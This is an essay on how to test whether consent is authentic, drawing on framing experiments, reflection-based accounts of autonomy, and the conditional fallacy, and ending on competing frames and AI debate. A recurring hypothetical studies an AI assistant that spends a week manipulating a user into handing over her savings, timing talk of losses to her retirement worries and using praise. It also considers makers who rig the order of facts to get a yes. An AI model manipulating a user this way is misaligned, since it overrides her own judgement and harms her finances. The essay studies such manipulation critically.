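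Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, report that 75 per cent of participants overall chose surgery in the survival frame and 58 per cent in the mortality frame. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, report a larger difference, 82 per cent against 56, but their figures cover only 583 of the 1,153 participants. They add that the effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients. In their explanation, cutting the risk of immediate death from 10 per cent to zero seems a bigger improvement than raising immediate survival from 90 per cent to 100.

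Macchi and Zulato suspected a simpler cause. The mortality frame gave cumulative deaths of 10 during surgery, 32 by the end of the first year and 66 by the end of the fifth. Some readers added these figures and got 108 deaths among 100 patients. Macchi and Zulato first repeated the experiment with 150 students in Milan and found a very large effect. With another 180 students, they compared the original wording with one that gave the additional deaths in each period: 10 during surgery, 22 more within a year and 34 more within five years.

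| Experiment | Chose surgery, survival frame | Chose surgery, mortality frame | Highest possible consistent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McNeil and colleagues, overall | 75% | 58% | 83% |
| Macchi and Zulato, repeat of the original | 81.3% | 20.0% | 38.7% |
| Macchi and Zulato, second experiment, original wording | 64.4% | 22.2% | 57.8% |
| Macchi and Zulato, second experiment, additional deaths | 73.3% | 71.1% | 97.8% |

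The effect nearly disappeared when readers no longer had to work out which deaths the totals included. In a third experiment, which used only mortality figures, 51.8 per cent of those who read the original wording said the numbers were wrong, compared with 11.4 per cent of those who read about additional deaths.

Misread totals probably do not explain every such result. Some researchers have found framing effects even when they gave the deaths for each period separately, though one unpublished study found none. Macchi and Zulato regard their interpretation as only one possibility. But their results show that the same population can look very unstable or almost perfectly stable depending on how the tester sets out the numbers, so someone who used the original wording to test consent would have failed many people for misreading a table.

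The direction of the wording effect also varies. In Tversky and Kahneman's problem about a deadly disease, people tend to prefer the certain option when they read about lives saved, and the gamble when they read about deaths. In the lung cancer problem, survival figures make surgery more attractive, even though surgery carries the greater immediate risk. A tester therefore has to measure which way a wording pushes people rather than infer it from whether the wording mentions gains or losses.

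Framing also affects how people judge a single treatment. *Doctors and Patients' Susceptibility to Framing Bias* describes a randomised survey of 1,431 doctors and 1,121 recently hospitalised patients, who read about a hypothetical trial in which 96 per cent of patients survived on a new drug and 94 per cent on an old one. Among the patients surveyed, 51.7 per cent judged the new drug more effective when they saw survival rates, and 66.8 per cent did when they saw death rates. The proportion was 89.3 per cent among those who saw only the relative reduction in deaths, of about a third. That description leaves out how rare deaths were, so it is not equivalent to the other two, and people have good reason to respond to it differently. The doctors' answers were similar.

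Across studies, people have been about one and a half times as likely to prefer surgery after reading survival figures as after reading mortality figures. Framing has had less obvious effects on decisions about immunisation and health habits. The evidence for framing effects is also less convincing in studies that were better conducted or looked at actual decisions, so hypothetical choices about lung cancer treatment may be a poor guide to how often real patients would change their decision with the wording.

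### Asking different people or asking one person twice

In a comparison between groups, each participant sees only one wording, so their answer to one cannot affect their answer to another. But the comparison can miss many people whose answers depend on the wording, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. Macchi and Zulato's 2.2-point difference could mean that almost everyone would have given the same answer to both wordings, or that 20 per cent would have switched one way and about 18 per cent the other.

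Asking each person under both wordings would reveal these switches, and Goldin and Reck say that identifying consistent people would then be trivial. But they warn that the order in which people see the frames may affect their choices. A patient may repeat her first answer just to seem consistent, and she would then pass the test even if the first wording had manufactured her agreement. Or she may notice what the tester is doing and correct herself, in which case the test itself has made her more consistent. A longer delay between the two questions makes her less likely to remember her first answer, but it gives her more time to change her mind for reasons unrelated to the wording.

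Some people will also answer the same question differently a week later. Suppose 12 per cent change their answer when the wording changes and 8 per cent do so when it stays the same. The change of wording may then account for only about 4 points, and a tester who attributed all 12 to framing would overestimate its effect by a factor of three.

An experiment could combine the two methods. Researchers would randomly choose which wording each person hears first and compare the first answers, which nothing earlier in the experiment has affected. They would then ask everyone again, using the other wording for some and the same wording for the rest. This would give a much better estimate of how many people switch because of the wording, but it could not show whether a particular patient who switched would have changed her mind anyway.

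### Can people be made less sensitive to frames?

Writing down advantages and disadvantages has some experimental support. Almashat, Ayotte and colleagues (2008), in *Framing effect debiasing in medical decision making*, gave 102 undergraduates three medical scenarios. Framing affected the control group's choices in two of the three scenarios, but students who first listed the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment showed no framing effect in either.

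This is encouraging, but the experiment was small. If the students were divided evenly between the exercise and the control group, and then between frames, each comparison was between two groups of about 25 people. The margin of error for a difference between groups of that size can be as large as 28 percentage points, more than the 17-point effect McNeil and colleagues found overall, so the exercise may have reduced the effect without eliminating it.

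Woodhead (2006), in *Debiasing the Framing Effect in Younger and Older Adults' Medical Decision Making*, found that a debiasing questionnaire worked for younger adults but not older ones. The lung cancer scenarios gave cumulative probabilities, probabilities for each period, or life expectancy. Younger adults in the control group showed framing effects with both kinds of probability, while those who completed the questionnaire showed none. Older adults in the control group showed the effect only with probabilities for each period, but those who completed the questionnaire showed it with both kinds. The thesis came from the same research group as the later undergraduate experiment, so it is not an independent replication. Still, many people who face decisions about cancer are old, and an exercise tested mainly on students may not help them.

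Statistical education may also reduce framing effects. Borracci, Arribalzaga and colleagues taught effect size, probability and sampling to second-year medical students and residents, and they give their conclusion in the paper's title, *Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students*. General expertise seems to offer less protection. In Macchi and Zulato's first experiment, the frame strongly affected statistics students, medical students and students of other subjects.

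Even a partly successful exercise could help to show what people who switch would settle on. Goldin and Reck extend their data example to a change that makes people less sensitive to the policy without altering what they want, as simpler privacy controls might. Suppose that agreement is now 45 per cent under opt-in and 50 per cent under opt-out. The share of customers who choose consistently has risen from 75 to 95 per cent, and the share who consistently agree from 40 to 45 per cent. So only a quarter of the newly consistent 20 per cent prefer to agree, compared with 53 per cent of those who were consistent before. A company that assumed its suggestible customers wanted the same as the others would have overestimated how many of them wanted to agree.

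Goldin and Reck's calculation is valid only if the change doesn't alter people's preferences. That is plausible for simpler privacy controls but less so for writing a list of advantages and disadvantages. A patient who writes one may think of her grandchildren, or of a friend who had the same operation, and end up wanting something she didn't want before.

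## Can consent be judged by what a person would accept on reflection?

Reflection tests check whether a person would still consent after calm and informed thought. A patient who changes her mind while listing advantages and disadvantages may be closer to knowing what she wants, and reflection tests rely on that possibility, although the change would spoil a measurement of how wording affects her. Unlike rewording a question, a reflection test could detect an influence that changed Maria's aims, as long as she thinks about those aims and how she came to have them.

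Most of the philosophy behind these tests is about autonomy (whether a desire is really a person's own) or well-being (whether satisfying it would be good for her) rather than consent. Using it to test consent requires the further assumption that consent is authentic if the desire behind it passes such a test.

### Whose desire is it?

*Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. An addict can crave a drug and also want not to act on the craving. If he acts on it anyway, he can say that a force other than his own moved him to take the drug. Course notes from Pomona College summarise Frankfurt's idea of a free will as conformity between the two levels of desire.

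Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, added that people have to reflect critically on what motivates them and identify with it. He also limited how they may come to identify with it. In his later wording, which Vice (1999) quotes in *Personal Autonomy*, no influence may make the process "in some way alien to the individual". If the assistant had trained Maria to approve of her new wish, her approval might not count.

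Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, lists Richard Brandt among the many philosophers who think that what is good for a person depends on what she would want if she were fully informed about her options, including what each would be like. Sobel's example is a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. She would presumably stop wanting this if she knew, so satisfying her desire would do her little good.

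John Christman's account of autonomy centers on how a person's desires arose. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the three conditions that Christman (1991) set out in *Autonomy and Personal History* for a person to be autonomous with respect to a desire. First, she did not resist the desire's development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted had she attended. Second, factors that inhibit self-reflection do not explain her lack of resistance. Third, her reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception. In a later chapter, *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman asks instead whether she would feel deeply alienated from the desire if she reflected on it in light of how it arose. By alienation he means feeling constricted by the desire as if by an outside force, and wanting to reject it and resist its effects.

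*Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) is the only one of the five that is directly about consent. Enoch thinks that what a person would have agreed to can matter morally when it reflects commitments she identifies with.

Anyone turning these ideas into a test would have to decide what to tell the person, whether to reveal how someone influenced her, and how favourable her verdict must be.

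| | What information does she get? | Does she learn how she was influenced? | What must her verdict be? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Frankfurt** | None in particular | Not required | She wants this desire to move her |
| **Dworkin** | Whatever critical reflection needs | Not necessarily, but the influence must not have taken over her reflection | She identifies with what motivates her |
| **Brandt** | Full information about the options | Only if it bears on the options | She still wants the option |
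| **Christman** | The history of the desire | Yes | She does not repudiate the desire |
| **Enoch** | Depends on the case | Not required | She would agree, from commitments she identifies with |

The tests in different rows might give different results for Maria. Her consent would probably pass a test modelled on Brandt's view, because she already has true and complete information about fees, risks and returns. Under Christman's version, someone would have to tell her that the talk of losses began after she mentioned her worries about retirement.

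Taylor argues in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* that neither ignorance nor false belief makes a decision less autonomous. Even if he is right, and a patient who misunderstands an operation may choose it autonomously, her agreement is weak evidence that she wants the operation she is going to have, so a test of authentic consent still has reason to correct her mistake.

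### Agreement that collapses when the method comes out

The best argument for a reflection test is that it explains a common reaction. If a person agrees to something, then rejects it as soon as she learns how the other party got her to agree, people tend to think something was wrong with her agreement from the start. This reaction is hard to explain by her knowledge of the options alone, because that knowledge may not have changed.

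Christman imagines a woman who discovers that she is devoted to revolutionary activities only because somebody kidnapped and tortured her years ago. She had suppressed the memory. He thinks her autonomy is clearly in question if she would disavow her revolutionary attitudes once she realised how she came to hold them. It is in question even before she finds out, because the test is how she would react.

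Christman adds that the person has to reject the desire itself because of its history, not only the history. Someone may think that her parents raised her too strictly and still be content with how she turned out. Similarly, Maria could be angry about the assistant's methods and still want her savings invested, and on Christman's view her anger would not count against her consent.

If Maria withdraws her consent after learning about the assistant's methods, her wish to invest may still have been her own. She gave the assistant continuing authority over her money, and its methods are evidence about whether it deserves that authority. She may have decided that it is untrustworthy, as she might after reading bad reviews. In that case, she lacked a relevant fact when she agreed, which is a familiar problem with informed consent. To distinguish distrust of the assistant from a wish that was never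 hers, a tester could ask whether she would now make the same investment through an ordinary bank.

### Approving or only not rejecting

Frankfurt and Dworkin require some form of approval, while Christman only requires that the person not be alienated. Christman points out that most people have conflicting motives and live with them in a spirit of ironic acceptance. They do not wholeheartedly endorse everything that moves them, but it would be odd to conclude that little they do is their own. He also thinks identification can be too weak a requirement if it only means acknowledging that a trait is part of oneself, because a person can acknowledge a trait she loathes.

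Quante (2013), in *Autonomous by Default*, criticises Christman for replacing identification with non-alienation. The title suggests that the worry may be that a desire could count as a person's own just because she has nothing against it. The choice between the two conditions affects which mistake a test of consent makes more often. A test that required endorsement would probably reject the authentic consent of a patient who agrees to a colonoscopy with a shrug, because she doesn't deeply endorse her wish to have one. But suppose Maria hears how the assistant persuaded her, finds it slightly embarrassing and can't be bothered to undo it. She would pass a test that only requires her not to repudiate her wish, even if the week of conversations manufactured her consent.

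I would expect the weaker requirement to be more workable for consent if it weren't for cases like Maria's, where the stakes are high and the agreement covers many later decisions.

 A tester could ask for more than a shrug in those cases and accept one for a routine procedure.

People who cannot imagine giving up their deepest commitments can also pass the non-alienation test. Christman thinks it unrealistic to require that people be able to reject commitments that define them completely, according to a review of his later book, *The Politics of Persons*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A devout patient can therefore pass without having seriously considered abandoning her faith.

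### Why it matters what someone would have said

Enoch's argument starts with patients who will die without a blood transfusion. One is terrified of needles, and another is a Christian Scientist whose religion, in the example, forbids transfusions. Both are unconscious, and both would have refused if awake. Enoch thinks doctors may treat the patient who fears needles, but that treating the Christian Scientist is at least more troubling.

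Enoch explains the difference by saying that the anxious patient regards his fear as something he is stuck with and would like to overcome, while the Christian Scientist's commitment is part of who she is. Treating her against it would be an "assault on her very self". What the patients would have said cannot explain the difference, since both would have said no. What they would have said if they were rational cannot explain it either, because Enoch stipulates that rationality would have rid one of his fear and the other of her faith. He thinks the difference would remain even if both were glad of the transfusion afterwards.

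The test is therefore what a person would accept under conditions that bring out the desires she identifies with and filter out those that feel alien to her. Maria has been saving for a flat for years, but she has wanted to hand over her savings for only a week. That gives some reason to think her desire for the flat is deeper, though how long she has had a desire is an imperfect guide, since a recent convert's faith can be deep too.

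One objection is that hypothetical consent adds no reason beyond the patient's own reasons for consenting. If a patient would have agreed to a transfusion because she loves her children and wants to live, those seem to be reasons enough to treat her. Enoch replies by comparing hypothetical consent to solubility. Several physical structures can make a substance soluble in water, and sometimes the best explanation of a biological fact is that the substance is soluble, whichever structure it has. Similarly, a Jehovah's Witness and a Christian Scientist might refuse blood because of different doctrines, but a doctor who believes neither doctrine has the same reason to withhold it from both patients, because each would refuse out of a deep commitment.

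Enoch also explains why hypothetical consent cannot replace asking people. He distinguishes non-alienation from sovereignty, which is having the last say over one's own affairs. If his daughter keeps the salt from him at dinner because she worries about his health, she threatens none of his deep commitments, but she makes a decision that belongs to him. Hypothetical consent can sometimes satisfy the concern for non-alienation, but never the concern for sovereignty. If a person has refused sex, for example, what she would have agreed to under other conditions cannot make sex with her permissible.

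The distinction also matters when someone has said yes. Enoch imagines a Christian Scientist who is as committed as any other but, faced with death, gives in and asks for the transfusion. His consent goes against his deepest commitments, so it would presumably fail a reflection test. Enoch still thinks the doctors should clearly treat him, perhaps because the decision is his or because he has such good reasons to live. Failing a reflection test therefore does not by itself make consent invalid.

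Ordinary opinion seems to agree. The Wellcome Centre for Ethics and Humanities' *The Role of Autonomy in Medical Consent*, an abstract for a talk, describes studies in which people regarded consent as valid if the person could make autonomous decisions, even if she did not make this one rationally or authentically. Such studies show how people use the idea of valid consent, but they don't show how to tell whether a decision was authentic.

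### When someone has shaped the reflection too

A person reflects using abilities and standards that others may have given her. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, raises this problem for views like Frankfurt's, which appeal to a person's desires about her own desires. Such desires cannot guarantee that a choice is her own, because indoctrination can produce them too.

Christman recognizes this problem in *Autonomy and Personal History*. He rejects the idea that a person is autonomous if her desires and principles fit together, because brainwashers could give her a perfectly coherent set that lasted her whole life. He also notes that conditioning could be so strong that she would still identify with a desire after learning where it came from. If the revolutionary's kidnappers had conditioned her more thoroughly, she might learn everything they did and still be grateful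 to them.

Mele found a further gap in Christman's original conditions, which required rationality only in past reflection, actual or hypothetical, on how a desire developed. It seems that someone whose desire developed sensibly could therefore count as autonomous even if she had since lost the ability to think rationally about it. Christman told Mele in correspondence that he wanted the condition to cover present rationality too, and Mele called this a step in a promising direction. The change deals with damaged reasoning, but a person may reason very well from standards that someone else has engineered.

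Christman responds to that harder problem by restricting what counts as reflection. In the later chapter, Christman excludes reflection under factors that prevent normal self-awareness and guarantee a particular verdict. Examples include drugs that destroy concentration, torture, intimidation, and an education that severely limited a person's chances to raise questions. Christman also intends the restriction to stop a regress in which each act of reflection would need another to certify it.

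Christman's condition deals well with brainwashing but less well with Maria's case. A week of conversations doesn't guarantee what she will decide, and she can think about it with a clear head. But suppose the assistant praised her for taking charge until she began to judge her choices by how decisive they were. When she looks back on her yes, she approves of it by that standard. If the tester ignores the praise, she may pass even though her consent was manufactured. If the tester treats the praise as a distortion, he needs a way to distinguish it from a good friend's encouragement, which also changes people's standards. The test was supposed to help make that distinction. Christman concedes that everyone reflects in systematically distorted ways and that his condition therefore needs refining.

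### Asking people to reflect

We cannot observe what Maria would think after ideal reflection, but we can give her facts and time and then ask her. Medicine and politics both have methods for this. A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that explains the options and their likely results and helps the patient consider which results matter most to her. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a sample of the public, give them balanced briefing materials and time to discuss the issue with each other and with experts, and then survey them again. Waiting periods before assisted dying similarly give patients time to reconsider.

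The simplest way to measure the effect of exercises that prompt reflection, such as decision aids for patients, is to compare people who go through them with similar people who do not. As with different wordings, the comparison does not show which people changed their minds. It also does not show whether patients who used a decision aid changed their minds because they learned something, thought harder about their values, or were steered by the aid. Even if fewer patients chose surgery after using the aid, that would not show that doctors had manufactured anyone's consent to it, since some patients may simply have known too little.

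In a group discussion, a participant may change her answer because a good argument convinced her or because she wants to fit in. Surveys taken before and after the discussion cannot distinguish between the two. A comparison group that answers both surveys without deliberating can show how much opinion would have moved anyway, but not whether argument or conformity caused the rest of the change.

Reflection can also change or hide the attitude it is supposed to reveal. Christman describes someone who tells her partner at breakfast that she has been reconsidering the value of their relationship. Even if she concludes that she is more committed than ever, the announcement may shake their bond, and he thinks something similar can happen within one person's mind. Defining her commitment by what she would feel after such reflection would risk the conditional fallacy, because reflecting can change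 the commitment. His other example is Thomas Hardy's character Jude, who is married but in love with his cousin Sue. When Jude thinks about his feelings, he persuades himself that they are only a friend's concern, but his jealousy is better evidence of what he wants than this considered opinion.

An unchanged answer needs the same caution. Christman cites research showing that people resist information that unsettles their self-image and look for flaws in evidence that makes them look bad. Maria may stand by her yes because she prefers to think of herself as a sensible woman who made a sensible decision. This is a problem if her reflection is supposed to report her motives accurately, but Christman does not think it has to. In his view, people have authority to speak for their values because the values are theirs to adopt, even if they are not the best judges of their own psychology.

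The makers of Maria's assistant could learn more from an experiment than from asking users to think again. They could take users who have already agreed, randomly split them into two groups, and give both groups a week to reconsider and the same facts about the investments. One group would also get an honest account of how the assistant had persuaded them. If many more people in that group withdrew, the difference would show the effect of learning about the method, apart from the effects of time and financial information. The makers could then ask those who withdrew whether they would make the same investment through a bank. Those who said yes would mostly be rejecting the assistant, while those who said no would be more likely to have turned against the wish it had encouraged.

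## When do reflection tests give wrong answers?

Thinking about a commitment can change it, as in Christman's example of the couple at breakfast. A tester who knows this can often allow for it. The problem is worse for a philosopher who defines authentic consent as whatever a person would agree to if she were calm and informed, because that definition can give the wrong answer even when nobody has distorted the person's thinking.

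Shope (1978), in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, gave the mistake its name. He thought that many philosophers had made it and that nobody had yet described it clearly. Most of his examples came from theories of knowledge, but he also found it in John Rawls's definition of "good". The definitions at risk have this form:

x has property P if and only if x would respond in way R if condition C held.

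Someone who offers such a definition commits the conditional fallacy if she overlooks that C's coming to hold could change whether x has P. *The conditional fallacy* (Bonevac, Dever and Sosa, 2006) opens with a familiar definition of this kind, on which a lump of sugar is soluble if it would dissolve whenever and wherever someone submerged it in water. This definition seems right, because getting sugar wet does not first make it insoluble.

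Other properties do change when tested. *Minkish dispositions* uses the example of an electrical wire, defined as live at noon if it would conduct a current when a conductor touched it at noon. Schrenk (2010), in *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism*, describes a machine that cuts the power the instant a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live, but no current would flow in a test, so it counts as dead under the definition. A machine that did the reverse would switch on a dead wire at the first touch, so that wire would count as live. David Lewis discusses both kinds of case in *Finkish Dispositions* and proposes asking what the wire would do if, throughout the test, it kept the physical property that makes it live.

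### People who change under the test

Becoming calm and informed can change what a person wants, much as the machine changes the wire. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay on using idealised preferences to guide AI, gives the example of someone who wants to see a film and would benefit from looking up the session times. A fully informed version of her wouldn't want to look them up, because she would already know them.

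Reflection tests can also wrongly reject consent when people agree to something to make up for a lack of knowledge or calm. Nadia earns enough to live on, but when she is anxious she spends her rent money. She knows this, so she agrees to let her brother hold her bank card and pay her bills. If she were calm and fully informed, she would handle money well and refuse his help because she wouldn't need it. A test that compares her actual agreement with that refusal would wrongly count her consent as inauthentic. She agreed because she accurately understands her own weakness, which is good evidence that her consent expresses her judgement.

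Lewis's remedy does not help much here. The tester would have to keep Nadia's reason for agreeing in place during the test, but her reason is that she isn't calm about money, and the test requires her to be calm.

Tom needs a heart operation. He tells the surgeon that he agrees to it but does not want to hear the death rate. A fully informed Tom could not waive this information, because he would already have it. The test therefore either rejects the waiver or gives no result. Running the test on Tom in real life would also require telling him the figures, which he asked the surgeon not to do.

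The test can also give a false pass. Suppose a guide flatters a nervous beginner into agreeing to a difficult climb. A calm and fully informed version of the beginner would know every hold on the route and happily go, so the agreement would pass the test even though the guide manufactured it.

### Asking the idealised self for advice

The standard repair keeps the idealised self but changes what that self has to decide. Shemmer's *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011) traces how philosophers of well-being arrived at this repair. They started with full information about the options, as in Brandt's view, then added the ability to understand that information, experience of the possible lives, and rationality in choosing means to ends. Each addition makes the idealised self better informed but less like the actual person. An uneducated labourer's idealised self might have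 learned mathematics and come to love proving theorems, but that love has little to do with a good life for the labourer.

Peter Railton's solution was to ask the idealised self for advice. In his 1986 paper, quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), an ordinary person, A, becomes A+, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and knows everything about A's psychology, circumstances and history. A+ then tells us what he "would want his non-idealized self A to want" in A's actual situation. Michael Smith defended a similar view of reasons for action, in which the idealised self serves as an adviser rather than an example to copy.

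This advice model handles all three cases better. Nadia's idealised self needs no help with money but knows that Nadia does, so she can want Nadia to hand over the card. Tom's idealised self knows the death rate and can still want Tom not to hear it, perhaps because Tom would spend three weeks frightened and then agree anyway. If there were a gentler treatment that Tom would prefer, his idealised self would want him to hear the death rate. An expert version of the nervous climber would probably not want a beginner on that route.

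The repair does not remove the fallacy completely. In a classroom example from *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?*, A's strongest wish is never to become stupider than he was, and he wants to die if that ever happens. A+ may share this wish. But A+ is vastly cleverer than A, so when he considers being in A's condition, he sees a catastrophic decline and wants to die, even though A has not declined. One solution is to tie the wish to A's actual abilities, so that A+ only wants not to fall below those. Another is for A+ to suppose that he has always been in A's condition.

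In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argued that the whole approach is unworkable, and one of his objections resembles this example. An idealised self who has known far better lives might judge an ordinary life not worth living, much as someone might undervalue life after a severe brain injury by comparing it with life before. An idealised self with that bias would be a poor judge of consent to life-saving treatment.

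### What would the adviser care about?

Shemmer objects that the advice model does not say how the idealised self should choose her advice. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, this shows only what suits John. An idealised self also has aims of her own, and what she wants the actual person to do might serve those aims. Requiring her to be benevolent would help, but benevolence means promoting someone's well-being, which is what Railton was trying to define.

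A theory of consent can avoid that circle because it does not have to define well-being, but benevolence creates a different problem for it. Suppose Maria's idealised self is benevolent and can see that the investments will do well. She may then want Maria to agree, however the assistant got her agreement. Maria's consent would pass the test because it was good for her, even if it did not express her values and judgement. The advice model corrects Nadia's false fail, but it can produce false passes like this one.

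Shemmer proposes a limit that could reduce these wrong answers. The idealised self should give only advice that the actual person could in principle reasonably accept, meaning that someone she reasonably trusts could see the justification for it. In his example, an idealised self converts to a religion that the evidence permits but does not require. The convert would like his actual self to convert too, but the actual self would be unreasonable to do so. In Maria's case, the limit would exclude advice that makes sense only to someone with very different aims.

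Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, questions whether the actual person has any reason to care what her idealised self wants. Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's paper, illustrates the argument with someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her idealised self needs empathy to understand fully how uncomfortable this makes them, but she may lack that empathy. Her idealised self may want her to keep quiet, but she may care about this no more than someone who hates chocolate cares about the cravings of an imaginary self obsessed with it.

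Rosati's objection seems even more serious for authenticity than for well-being. Perhaps something can be good for a person who will never care about it, but it is strange to call someone's consent her own on the authority of an adviser whose concerns she does not share.

In a passage that Shemmer quotes, Rosati allows the adviser authority, even if the adviser is not the same person in the ordinary sense, as long as the fully informed standpoint addresses the concerns that made the person seek a wider view. Nadia's adviser easily meets this condition, because Nadia worries about her rent and the advice is about how to pay it. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies to another of Rosati's arguments, that such theories leave out a person's ideals of who she should be. He treats those ideals as part of her motivation. On that view, if the tactless friend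 wishes she were kinder, her adviser can appeal to that wish.

Norlin also points out that Rosati's arguments apply only if full information means everything there is to know. If it means everything the person herself is capable of knowing, Rosati might accept the resulting account. This narrower kind of full information is also much closer to what a real reflection test could provide.

### Lives that one person cannot compare

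Even an adviser with the right concerns might be unable to compare the lives a person could lead. Sobel argues that a person must live some lives to evaluate them, and that living one can make them unable to experience another without bias. Rosati makes a similar point, which Norlin explains with two choices. Someone can choose between liquorice and peach ice cream without acquiring new tastes, but someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is also choosing which sensibilities to develop. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives might no longer have a settled personality on which to base a preference.

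Sobel considered an adviser who lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life from a very different point of view may be quite unlike living it, so she could still misjudge it. The process might also drive her insane. A person's outlook also changes with age. The idealised version of Maria at thirty might disagree with the idealised version of her at sixty, and it is unclear which should advise her now.

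These objections matter less for decisions that don't require comparing whole lives. A patient can agree to a colonoscopy without doing so, but someone about to enter a convent may have to. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Against utilitarianism* that Sobel's case fails if the adviser may sometimes err. A tester who only wants evidence can allow for such errors, though a philosopher who uses the adviser to define what is good cannot easily do so.

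### Doing without the idealised self

Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, dropped idealisation altogether and argued that a person's well-being consists in getting what she actually desires. The obvious objection is that people want things by mistake, like the thirsty man in Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) who wants to drink from a glass that contains poison. Murphy thinks the simple theory can deal with desires that depend on false beliefs. For example, one could say that the man really wants water and that the poison would not satisfy this desire, without appealing to what a better-informed version of him would want. Chris Heathwood notes, however, that quite a number of philosophers treat defective desires as a decisive objection to theories based on what people actually want.

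Murphy was writing about well-being, but a test of consent could likewise check whether a person's yes fits everything else she now wants. Nadia would pass, because she wants to keep up with her rent, and so would Tom, because he wants the operation and does not want the figures. Maria would fail if she still wants to buy a flat in two years and the authority she gave puts her deposit at risk. But if the week of conversations replaced that wish with new ones, her yes may fit all her present desires and she would pass. Dropping idealisation avoids the conditional fallacy but gives up a reflection test's main advantage, which is that it can sometimes detect an influence on a person's aims.

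### The order of the facts

Anyone who reflects must consider the facts in some order. If reflection only changed beliefs, the order would not matter to a perfectly rational person. Under Bayes' rule, each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by some factor. Suppose Maria gives even odds that the investments will do better than her bank account. One report should double those odds, and a second, independent report should divide them by four. She ends up with odds of one to two whichever she reads first, because 2 × ¼ equals ¼ × 2.

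Facts that change what Maria cares about or notices may not work like this. If she first reads about an old woman who outlived her savings, she may start to care most about retirement, then take an article about rising property prices as a reason to give up on the flat, and say yes to the assistant. If she reads the same two things in the opposite order, she may first resolve to keep her deposit safe, then treat the old woman's story as a problem for later, and say no.

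So whoever chooses the order of the facts may be able to choose the verdict. If the assistant's makers organised the reflection meant to check the assistant, they could try different orders on other users and give Maria the one that most often ended in a yes. They could do this without telling her anything false or leaving anything out. An independent tester could not try every order, since even ten facts can be arranged in more than 3.6 million ways.

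In his later paper, Sobel describes how a careful test of someone's favourite ice cream might vary the order of the flavours and cleanse the palate between them. That works because the taste fades. Maria cannot unlearn what she has read, so giving her the same facts in another order would not show what she would have said if she had read them in that order first. Researchers could present the facts to different people in different orders, as they do with wordings. This could show how much the order matters overall, but not which answer was Maria's own.

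Dependence on order is more damaging to a definition. If authentic consent is what a person would accept after considering all the facts, the definition has to specify the order in which they consider them, and any choice seems arbitrary. Requiring a yes in every order could rule out the consent of many people with mixed feelings, while requiring a yes in at least one order could accept almost all of it. A defender might reply that some consent is neither clearly authentic nor clearly inauthentic, just as some people are borderline bald. That is plausible for people who were undecided, but less so for Maria if she had a settled plan before the week began.

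### Using reflection as evidence

Enoch's watch analogy, which Sobel discusses, helps explain why reflection works better as evidence. A person who wants to know the time has reason to keep her watch in good order because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. She would have no such reason if the watch's reading determined the time. Enoch argues that the natural reason for preferring idealised responses likewise applies only if they track a truth independent of them. Sobel replies that idealisation has another purpose, which is to base people's desires on an accurate understanding of what their options would be like.

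Sobel's reply may be enough for a theory of well-being, but consent seems more like Enoch's watch example. Whether the assistant manufactured Maria's yes depends on what she valued and what happened during that week. Her later reflection can help show whether it did, but doesn't determine the answer.

Nadia is calm on some days, so her brother can ask her on one of them whether he should keep the card the next time she is anxious and wants it back. The tester therefore does not need an imaginary adviser. Tom cannot learn the figures and remain ignorant of them, but he could choose somebody he trusts to hear them and speak up if they included anything he would want to know. This is close to Shemmer's condition, with a real person in place of a hypothetical one.

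Someone with no stake in Maria's answer should choose what she reads and randomize the order. If she then says yes, the week of conversations may still have shaped the standards she used to judge. If she says no, the tester has good reason to remind her that she can withdraw the assistant's authority.

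## Does hearing a rival adviser make agreement more the person's own?

A tester with no stake in Maria's answer can give her a fair set of facts, but may not look hard for flaws in the assistant's plan. A rival adviser has more reason to look, because its job is to oppose the assistant. It can raise its objections at two different times, and the timing affects what we can learn from her answer.

Suppose the rival first speaks to Maria on the eighth day, after she has given the assistant authority over her savings. The rival then tests an agreement that already exists, and if she stands by it, her persistence is supposed to be evidence that the original yes was her own. If the rival is instead there all week, pointing out each evening that the talk of losses tends to follow her worries about retirement, it repairs the conditions under which she decides.

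Hearing a rival adviser is easier to defend as a way to repair consent than as a test of whether consent is authentic. Someone who has heard the main objection to a plan before agreeing to it usually understands the plan better, and nobody has to work out what she would have said otherwise. A test requires the further inference that her agreement was authentic because she still agreed after hearing the rival, and that inference can fail in several ways.

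One conversation can also both test Maria's first consent and let her consent again. If she hears the rival adviser on the eighth day and says yes again, her new consent can cover later transfers even if the assistant manufactured the first. But the assistant had only her first consent for any transfers it made overnight, so the test still matters for those.

### From competing frames to AI debate

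Political scientists studied rival persuaders before AI researchers did. Most framing experiments give each participant one frame, but voters usually hear both sides. In experiments published in 2004, James Druckman found that framing effects shrank or disappeared when participants also met the opposite frame, or discussed the problem with people who had seen it. Dennis Chong and Druckman (2007) then tested competing frames on two policy questions, urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Competition changed the influence of framing but did not eliminate it, and the quality of a frame mattered more than how often people heard it. A rival adviser with a weak case may therefore do little to protect a person from framing, even if it speaks often.

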